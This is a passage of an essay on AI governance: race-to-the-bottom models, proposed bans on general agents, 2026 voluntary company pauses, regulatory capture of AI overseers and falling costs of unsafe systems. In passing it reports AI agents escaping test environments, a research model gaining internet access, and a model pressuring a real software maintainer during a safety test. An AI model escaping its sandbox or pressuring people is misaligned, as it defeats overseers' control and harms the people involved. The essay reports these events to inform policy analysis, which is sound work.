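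The objection is that narrow services will come too late, even if they are safe and useful. It assumes that general agents improve faster and that somebody will build one. The first assumption is plausible, because a general agent can use whatever it learns in everything it does, while people who run separate services have to approve each new connection between them. Advocates of narrow services can respond by finishing the pivotal task sooner or by delaying everyone else.

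In his exchange with Ngo, Shah said that with enough delay, people could use services to build worldwide systems that control any new agents, much as governments now control most people. Ngo answered that this would need quite powerful services and very good global coordination, and he thought both unlikely. He added that if services proved fairly safe, people would probably decide that those who had warned about AI were wrong. Shah put the chance of something like his scenario at perhaps 5 per cent, and called the number completely made up.

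The comparison with governments makes the plan look more feasible than it is. Police can control most people partly because one person can rarely do much damage before the police arrive. Governments tolerate a steady rate of crime, but a single failure might be enough to defeat a system for controlling general agents.

### Speed against safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled why competing teams might neglect safety even though they all fear a disaster. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity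 between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, don't know how able they are. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and a win is worth 0.8, so it gains about 0.008. But a win is also 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, and the team wins half the time, so it loses about 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster there is 50 per cent. In general, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

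Information about the teams' abilities makes disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's ability is public, the leader will be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose the two teams have abilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The second team scores 0.5 if it takes no precautions, so the leader can't raise its own safety above 0.2 without risking defeat, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The average over all possible pairs of abilities is 67 per cent.

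The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding more teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when ability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does, and each team knows only its own ability. More teams then make it more likely that the winner is a highly able team, which has less need to cut corners.

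A company that uses bounded services and waits for people to check the results has in effect chosen a high *s*. Under the model, such a company will either lower its standards or risk losing to a company with lower ones. However, each team in the model chooses only once and never sees what its rivals are doing.

### Can rivals stop together?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other over time. Developing the technology further raises a firm's profits and the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. If its rival has stopped, a firm continues only while the annual percentage growth in its profits exceeds the annual risk of disaster. For example, if development adds 20 per cent a year to its profits, the firm continues when the risk is 5 per cent and stops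 once it reaches 20 per cent.

When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond this point, because each knows that its rival would follow. Stopping there may still be far too late for everyone else, because the firms in the model have only their profits to lose and don't consider the harm a disaster would do to the public.

If firms are slow to find out whether a rival has stopped, they may never stop themselves. The first to stop could wait so long for its rival to notice and respond that stopping isn't worthwhile, and if neither stops, disaster is certain. Firms also race until disaster strikes if each thinks it quite likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end, and somewhat faster monitoring can do harm by tempting each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.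 With high trust, two rational firms will very probably stop.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, whereas here it usually helps, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a team to take risks, while knowing that a rival has stopped can make it safe for the team to stop too. Inspectors should therefore report whether a laboratory is obeying the rules and reveal as little as possible about how good its research is. AI services might do this better than people if, as Forethought suggests, they could inspect a site without disclosing anything except whether it complies.

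Other models give less reason for hope. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is, because they lose so much by coming second. A bigger shared disaster doesn't deter a player who expects a rival to cause it anyway. But that expectation may be wrong, and governments that act on it can make it come true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing has severe problems even for a country that cares only about its own interests.

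### Ten actors over five years

Both models describe companies that want to win a race, but a ban also has to stop anyone who joins later. Suppose ten actors could each build a general agent, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding off in any given year. The chance that all ten hold off for one year is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Over five years, it is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent.

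Monitoring improves these odds if inspectors find projects before they succeed. If inspectors stop nine out of ten projects in time, each actor's chance of building an agent falls from 5 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, and the chance that nobody builds one within five years rises to 78 per cent. If penalties also halve the number of attempts, that chance rises to 88 per cent. Over twenty years, it would be only about 61 per cent, even with both measures.

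Penalties work much better when detection is likely. Suppose a secret project would be worth $10 billion to a company that got away with it, and nothing to a company that was caught. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the fine has to exceed $40 billion for the project to lose money on average. At 80 per cent, a fine of just over $2.5 billion is enough. No fine will deter somebody who expects the agent to make them too powerful to punish, so stopping them depends on finding the project early.

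Real actors don't decide independently. If each holds off mainly because the others do, all ten are more likely to hold off for five years than the calculation implies, but the first violation could then lead to several more.

### Laws that would allow narrow AI

Several proposals would ban general agents, or the superintelligent systems that might follow them, while leaving narrow AI legal. They differ in which systems they would ban.

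In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) draws the line at systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system would be allowed to have any two of these properties. For example, it could be brilliant within one field, or general but dependent on constant human oversight. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and expects people to combine them into larger systems that humans still oversee, which is close to Drexler's proposal.

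Governments would limit how much computing power developers may use to train and run a system. They could enforce the limits through security features built into specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. Developers who combined all three properties in one system would also face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm it caused even if they hadn't been careless. Makers of more limited systems would have some legal protection.

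The main difficulty is that a developer could easily combine the three properties after an inspection. A company could train a general model legally and later connect it to software that lets it act without supervision. Caps on computing power would limit how capable the system was and how fast it ran, but computing power isn't a measure of autonomy. Liability would discourage established companies from trying this, although nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

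*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes banning AI systems that improve other AI systems, that can break out of the environment they run in, or whose abilities developers can't bound in advance. Regulators would enforce the ban through licences and limits on computing power, with the aim of preventing superintelligence for twenty years. Banning these abilities targets the danger more closely than limiting computing power alone. However, Anthropic says that Claude already leads a quarter of its AI research, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of their test environment. Regulators would therefore have to withdraw systems that companies rely on, which is much harder than refusing permission for new ones.

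The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards, since training the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations.

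The United States and China would lead a coalition to find existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access to them. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about four years to reach the upper limit and two weeks to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore make secret runs above the upper limit very slow, but people could still do many smaller runs without the required approval.

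The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Scher and colleagues think this ban can be verified because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. The agreement would allow safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first, and other members could eventually take stronger measures to disrupt their projects.

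Scher and colleagues want every country to take part in a halt that lasts until the alignment problem is solved, possibly for decades. They think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only those two countries might gain a couple of years. They also doubt that people could rely on defensive technology instead, because attackers are likely to have capable AI before defenders have secured everything. The slow repairs to open-source software in 2026 support this doubt.

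Critics can object to the research ban, the surveillance or the risk of authoritarian abuse, which Scher and colleagues admit are real drawbacks. In 2026, the more serious objection comes from their own argument that limits on training would be enough only if countries stopped before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Once a model can do great harm or automate much of AI research, governments also have to control how people run it, which requires far more intrusive inspections. Developers may already have trained such a model. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

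A ban on larger training runs would also limit the services' capabilities, because developers now make most specialised language models by adapting general ones. People would have much more time, but they would have to use weaker services derived from existing models. The plan would work only if those services were good enough for the pivotal task.

### What rivals did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Its policy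 therefore would not make it pause in a close race, where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the greatest danger.

By July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. Because the technical and political means to slow down automated AI research didn't exist, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop them, but they didn't ask for a pause.

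After the break-in at Hugging Face, the companies began to slow down voluntarily. In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Amodei published a plan for slower development on 12 September, and that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Later that month OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments, and they found several ways out. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

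These pauses show that a leading company can stop, at least briefly, without waiting for its rivals. Unlike the stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they were reversible. OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended, and no agreement obliged its rivals to pause too. The voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House in late September didn't change this.

The agreement between the United States and China was similarly modest. On 25 September they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should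 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests could eventually make verification easier, but the countries had not agreed to any verifiable limits.

When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Donald Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* adds that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

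On the day of the meeting, a new American rule took effect to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, and that China threatened countermeasures. Enforcing such controls gives the United States practice in tracking chips, which MIRI's agreement would need. But MIRI wants China to help run the system, and China has little reason to reveal where its chips are to a government trying to deny it more.

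The companies went further on 30 November. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and requiring developers to prove their safeguards before each new stage. Amodei asked Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

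Anthropic accepted a delay of 14 days alone but asked for 60 to 90 days if the law applied the delay to everyone. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion that the companies' problem is coordination rather than a simple wish to win. It is also consistent with a company wanting rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Anthropic of this and called the plan "regulatory capture". The delay to Anthropic's own training is some evidence against him, though the company had just raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing and had the money to wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and would recover part of the lost time.

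Ya Libnan's article found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In September, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) had named the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump.

Ngo predicted that people would dismiss the warnings about AI if services proved fairly safe. This hasn't been tested, because the systems caused enough trouble to alarm their makers. Soares thought the chance of an agreement among the companies was gone by 2015. That looks too pessimistic, but he has so far been right about governments.

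Soares also asked what an alliance of developers would do with its cooperation, since the alliance would still have to end the acute risk period before an outsider built a catastrophic system. AI services are one possible answer, but they need time. Anthropic is using its six weeks to move engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and alignment, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. That should make Anthropic's own systems safer, but six weeks is very short for work that protects everyone else. The teams that ARIA funds to build secure software work in eight-week cycles.

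## Whether oversight bodies can judge plans and stay independent

A longer pause would help only if somebody used the time well. Soares thought an alliance of developers would relieve a lot of the time pressure, provided its leaders could tell good plans from bad ones. Governments face the same difficulty in judging plans. To carry out a pivotal task with AI services, people need an oversight body that approves the tasks, audits the services and forbids unsafe systems. The auditors in an open agency also need to report to somebody who can act on their findings.

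An oversight body can fail because its officials can't tell a sound plan from an unsound one, or because they can but serve the companies they oversee. Somebody may also take over the body, and the services it commands, for their own purposes. These failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Telling sound plans from unsound ones

Soares accused bureaucrats of poor judgement, not corruption, when he wrote that they "can't tell real solutions from bad ones". Even fairly good judgement may not be enough, because most proposed plans will probably be bad.

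Suppose officials receive 1,000 plans, of which 10 per cent are sound. The reviewers pass 90 per cent of the sound plans and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. They therefore approve 90 sound plans and 270 unsound ones, and only a quarter of the approved plans are sound. In general, if a share *p* of the plans is sound, and reviewers pass a share *s* of the sound plans and *u* of the unsound ones, the share of approved plans that are sound is:

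*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *u*)

Changing one thing at a time gives these results:

| Change | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Share of approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Reviewers pass every sound plan | 100 | 270 | 27% |
| Reviewers pass only 5% of unsound plans | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Reviewers pass only 1% of unsound plans | 90 | 9 | 91% |
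| A second, independent panel of the same quality must also approve | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| The same unsound plans fool both panels | 81 | 270 | 23% |
| Only 1% of the plans are sound to begin with | 9 | 297 | 3% |

Getting better at detecting faults helps far more than getting better at recognizing good plans. A second panel helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first, but if it misses the same faults, it only rejects some good plans. The last row is especially worrying if AI services send officials a very large number of proposals. A success rate of a quarter might be fine for research grants, where failures mostly waste money, but it would be terrible for a plan that people can try only once.

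Officials lack good tests for AI where they most need them. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate the most capable models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision review of the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that nobody has an agreed way to measure a loss of human control or progress towards AI that improves itself, and that the blueprint never defines the "severe risk" on which several of its rules depend. Such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Without agreed tests, officials can't estimate how many unsound plans they are approving.

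Reviewers also need enough time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. If the same rule applied to the 1,000 plans, and reviewers who passed only 5 per cent of unsound plans finished just 800 reviews in time, the other 200 plans would go ahead automatically. Sound plans would then fall from 67 per cent to 30 per cent of those going ahead, undoing most of the benefit of the better tests. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late. She notes that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, and thinks the main difficulty would be paying for experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

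Officials who know they lack expertise will look for it elsewhere. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that it is often found at the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the answer. A lack of expertise can therefore lead to capture without anybody acting corruptly.

### How overseers come to serve the companies they oversee

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the best-known economic account of capture, Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He thought an industry would often prefer control over new competitors to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy. The American board that regulated airlines, for instance, hadn't allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

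Industries can also use rules against their rivals. In the early 1930s, American railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains. Lorries that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds.

Small groups can win these contests because each member has a lot at stake. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to five companies and costs 100 million households $10 each. Each company would gain an average of $200 million a year, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists, but hardly any household will campaign over $10.

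Stigler admitted that some regulation hurts the regulated industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he treated it as exceptional. A ProMarket retrospective says that he "overclaims", and his theory leaves little room for rules that help both the public and large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view. Requiring drug companies to prove that new medicines work may protect patients, but large companies can bear the cost far more easily than small ones.

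*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) explains why a legislature may not notice capture. In the model, a company knows something about its technology that Congress doesn't, and Congress relies on an agency to find it out. The agency sometimes fails. It can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds and claim that it found nothing. Congress can't distinguish this from an honest failure.

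The company can reward the agency's silence without a bribe. Officials may hope for a job in the industry, want to avoid public criticism, or like the people they deal with. Suppose hiding a result is worth $100 million to the company, and the company has to spend $2 to give the official something worth $1. It can then offer the official up to $50 million in value, so Congress would have to make honesty worth at least that much to the official. Laffont and Tirole find that it is better to reduce what companies can gain from the agency's decisions.

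Laffont and Tirole's model is about regulated prices, but it fits AI well. An official could test an AI model, find a dangerous ability and report that the results were inconclusive. Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group that benefits from inefficient regulation has more power when the gap in information is larger, and AI laboratories know far more about their systems than anyone else. Reducing the stakes is also hard, because an evaluator who can stop a release worth billions of dollars is much more useful to the public than one who can only write a report, but laboratories also have much more reason to capture that evaluator.

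### Evidence from AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad laws that companies had nothing to do with and good laws that they helped to write.

In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, interviewers asked AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, which kinds of influence mattered most.

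| Kind of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release only the favourable parts | 9 |
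| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |

A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily. A policy expert at a British think tank said companies can turn a political question in which many groups have a stake into a technical one.

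Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using rules against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of possible kinds of influence before asking about them, and did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The counts therefore reflect what these experts considered important and don't measure how often companies' attempts at influence succeeded. Wei and colleagues also cite a study of lobbying in Washington, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them.

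*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorted ways of influencing regulation into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. It describes a political fund, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. It also describes how Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues' interviewees, he then lobbied for an exemption from European rules, which would have helped Mistral.

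These examples show that companies try hard to influence policy. Birhane and colleagues say that they don't measure how much capture occurs, and their list is broader than Wei and colleagues' definition. One of the most common categories on that list covers companies that break laws or interpret them in contentious ways. Ignoring copyright law, for example, may do a lot of harm, but it isn't necessarily capture.

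American agencies usually have to invite public comments on proposed rules, and companies might use those comments to overwhelm the agencies with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by examining 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did.

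Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through comments alone. That is reasonable, but a company that can meet a minister in private may not need to back its comments with citations. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, also cited far more law than the companies did. Citations are only a rough guide to influence. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

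### Audits and evaluators in 2026

Several proposals in 2026 relied on outsiders to check AI companies. OpenAI's blueprint would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan objects that each developer would pay its own auditor. She also objects that the audit would test whether the company had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public reports were complete. She adds that hardly any qualified auditors exist. Because there are only about five leading developers, she thinks the government might do the audits faster and more independently itself.

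Khan is most concerned about how dangerous progress would be measured. CAISI would write the methods, but it would develop them with the companies and use the companies' own measurements. If the companies in effect decide what counts as dangerous, even a neutral law will favour them.

States have also turned to audits. OpenAI wants Congress to build on measures such as Illinois's audit legislation, SB 315, before overriding state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that overriding those laws before CAISI has working tests could leave a period with no effective rules. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 813 and AB 1405. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have allowed state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. A register makes it easier to complain about a bad auditor but doesn't change who pays auditors.

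The companies commit to less under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If a company ignored the findings, even an excellent auditor could do little under such an agreement except publish them with the company's permission.

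Evaluators who work inside a laboratory might learn more. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could notice problems during training, whereas METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident only for the dates that OpenAI allowed. But they would depend on the company for access and work beside its staff every day, and Laffont and Tirole expect both conditions to encourage silence. Their independence would depend largely on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they can warn a government without the company's permission.

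This industry support doesn't prove capture. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule may match what a company wants even if the company hasn't captured the regulator. A company may support an audit law because it fears a disaster, wants predictable rules or expects the law to hurt its rivals more. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money catching up.

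The companies also disagree. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system like aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That would bind Anthropic much more tightly than OpenAI's plan would bind OpenAI, although it could be harder on small companies. Anthropic's support for strict rules is therefore not enough evidence for David Sacks's accusation of "regulatory capture". Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes make such accusations to serve their own interests.

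Better evidence would show how a rule changed, who asked for the change and whether it made the public worse off. Birhane and colleagues come closer with the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its drafters, who worked with industry, weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Critics feared a change in this direction, but the sequence alone doesn't prove that companies caused it.

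### Control as a prize

A body that oversaw a pivotal task would have much more power than an ordinary regulator. It could decide who may build advanced AI, and might command services that monitor data centres, design defences and find flaws in other countries' software. People would want to control it for reasons other than AI companies' profits. For example, a government could turn the monitoring against its opponents, or officials could keep emergency powers after the emergency ended.

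*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. A single central regulator would attract pressure from all of them. Laffont and Tirole show that the harm from several interest groups can add up rather than cancel out.

An oversight body with expert staff and no industry funding could still obey a president who wanted to use it against rivals. Trump said he would name the person to oversee the White House accord. Elected presidents normally make appointments, but if the accord's overseer ever gained real power over AI, the winner of each election would gain it too.

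The evidence for this danger is mostly indirect, because nobody has yet created a body with so much control over advanced AI. But advocates of a pivotal process can't wait for direct evidence, because a group that seized such a body might use its AI services to stay in power.

### Possible remedies

Having several overseers can reduce the risk of capture, but the effect depends on how they share authority. Suppose there are three, and companies have a 20 per cent chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. If all three must approve a plan, the chance that companies have captured all of them is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If a company needs only one approval and can choose whom to ask, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Requiring all three approvals also blocks more sound plans. If each overseer independently rejects 10 per cent of sound plans,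 only about 73 per cent will pass.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recommends regulatory markets, in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services. Competition could produce better tests than a slow government agency would. It could also reward the most lenient regulator, unless a government checked the results and removed regulators that passed unsafe systems. That government would then need some of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. The case for these markets in AI is still theoretical.

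Hadfield also proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and disclose how they trained each one, which safety tests they ran and what they knew about its risks. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a dangerous model's use by suspending its registration. Governments already register cars, pesticides and medical devices, which is good evidence that registration is practical. But registration wouldn't help outsiders detect capture, because the disclosures would be confidential under Hadfield's proposal.

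Public records help researchers check claims about influence. Tran and colleagues could test a claim about companies' influence because American law requires most agencies to publish the comments they receive. Wei and colleagues had to rely on interviews, partly because so much influence happens in private. A public register of meetings, auditors' contracts and test results would let researchers check many more claims. Companies and governments would still have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as those that show how to attack a power grid.

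Governments can also build their own testing capacity. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that public testers can uncover dangerous behaviour in advanced models, though its summer test of Mythos 5 also allowed the model to pressure a real software maintainer. Khan thinks a credible American evaluator would have to hire people from AI laboratories, since few others have the skills. She recommends waiting periods between jobs and rules that keep officials out of decisions about their former employers.

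Strict limits on the jobs regulators can take after leaving office could make recruitment harder. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that regulators may accept lower salaries because they expect better-paid work afterwards, and that they take useful expertise with them. In their model, restricting later employment only under certain conditions can deter capture without closing off these careers. This result is theoretical, and a government would have to find conditions it could enforce.

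Finally, overseers could use AI services themselves. In a small example, Tran and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 identify 2,714 sources that simpler methods had failed to classify. They kept only the model's high-confidence answers, about half of the total, and classified the rest by hand. They checked 623 of the answers they had kept, and 620 were correct.

This is a sensible way to use a bounded service, since people handled the difficult cases and checked many of the easy ones. But judging a plan is much harder than identifying a source, and the reviewers in the worked example would need a service that was good at finding faults nobody had seen before. The best models also come from the companies that the overseers are supposed to judge, so an official who audited a company with its own model would have to worry about hidden bias as well as ordinary errors. Using models from several suppliers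 would make such bias easier to notice.

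## How fast unsafe systems become cheaper

If Soares is right that "the cost to build an unaligned AGI drops each year", even an overseer that judges plans well and stays independent will have more developers to watch every year. He offered no figures. Inspectors might come to know five rich companies well, but if the cost falls a thousandfold, they will also have to watch universities, criminal groups and wealthy enthusiasts, some of whom will be harder to deter or even to find. A defence people build with AI services would have to hold against all of them for as long as the danger lasts.

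### Why costs fall

The *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation, shows that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. The gains come in bursts, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as companies switched to a new generation of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives nearly the same average for computing hardware over six decades, an improvement of about 1.5 times a year.

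Developers also need less computation than before to reach a given level of performance. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency, a slightly misleading name because much of the gain seems to come from better training data.

A developer who is catching up can save more by training a small model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier language model's abilities while using 3 per cent of the computation. The 3 per cent excludes the computation already used to train the earlier model, so this method helps followers much more than leaders.

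Finally, a developer can release a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Anyone can then download and run the model without paying to train it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

### How researchers measure efficiency

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted text. They started from a known relationship between a model's error, its number of parameters *N* and the amount of text *D* in its training:

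error = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more in later years, and estimated how much more from the data. The computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold gain each year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, not the later stages that turn it into an assistant or teach it to reason.

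Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one score, *C*, and related it to the computation used in training, *F*:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra computation, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching the same score therefore took about 6 times less computation each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

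This estimate depends heavily on *k*, which the researchers could measure only in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Two families imply gains of 4 and 5 times a year, while the third implies 20. The researchers distrusted the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It examines how quickly other developers can match an ability after someone has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, the paper identifies the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less computation, then fits a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 per year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data fell by a factor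 of 57, which the paper rounds to 60.

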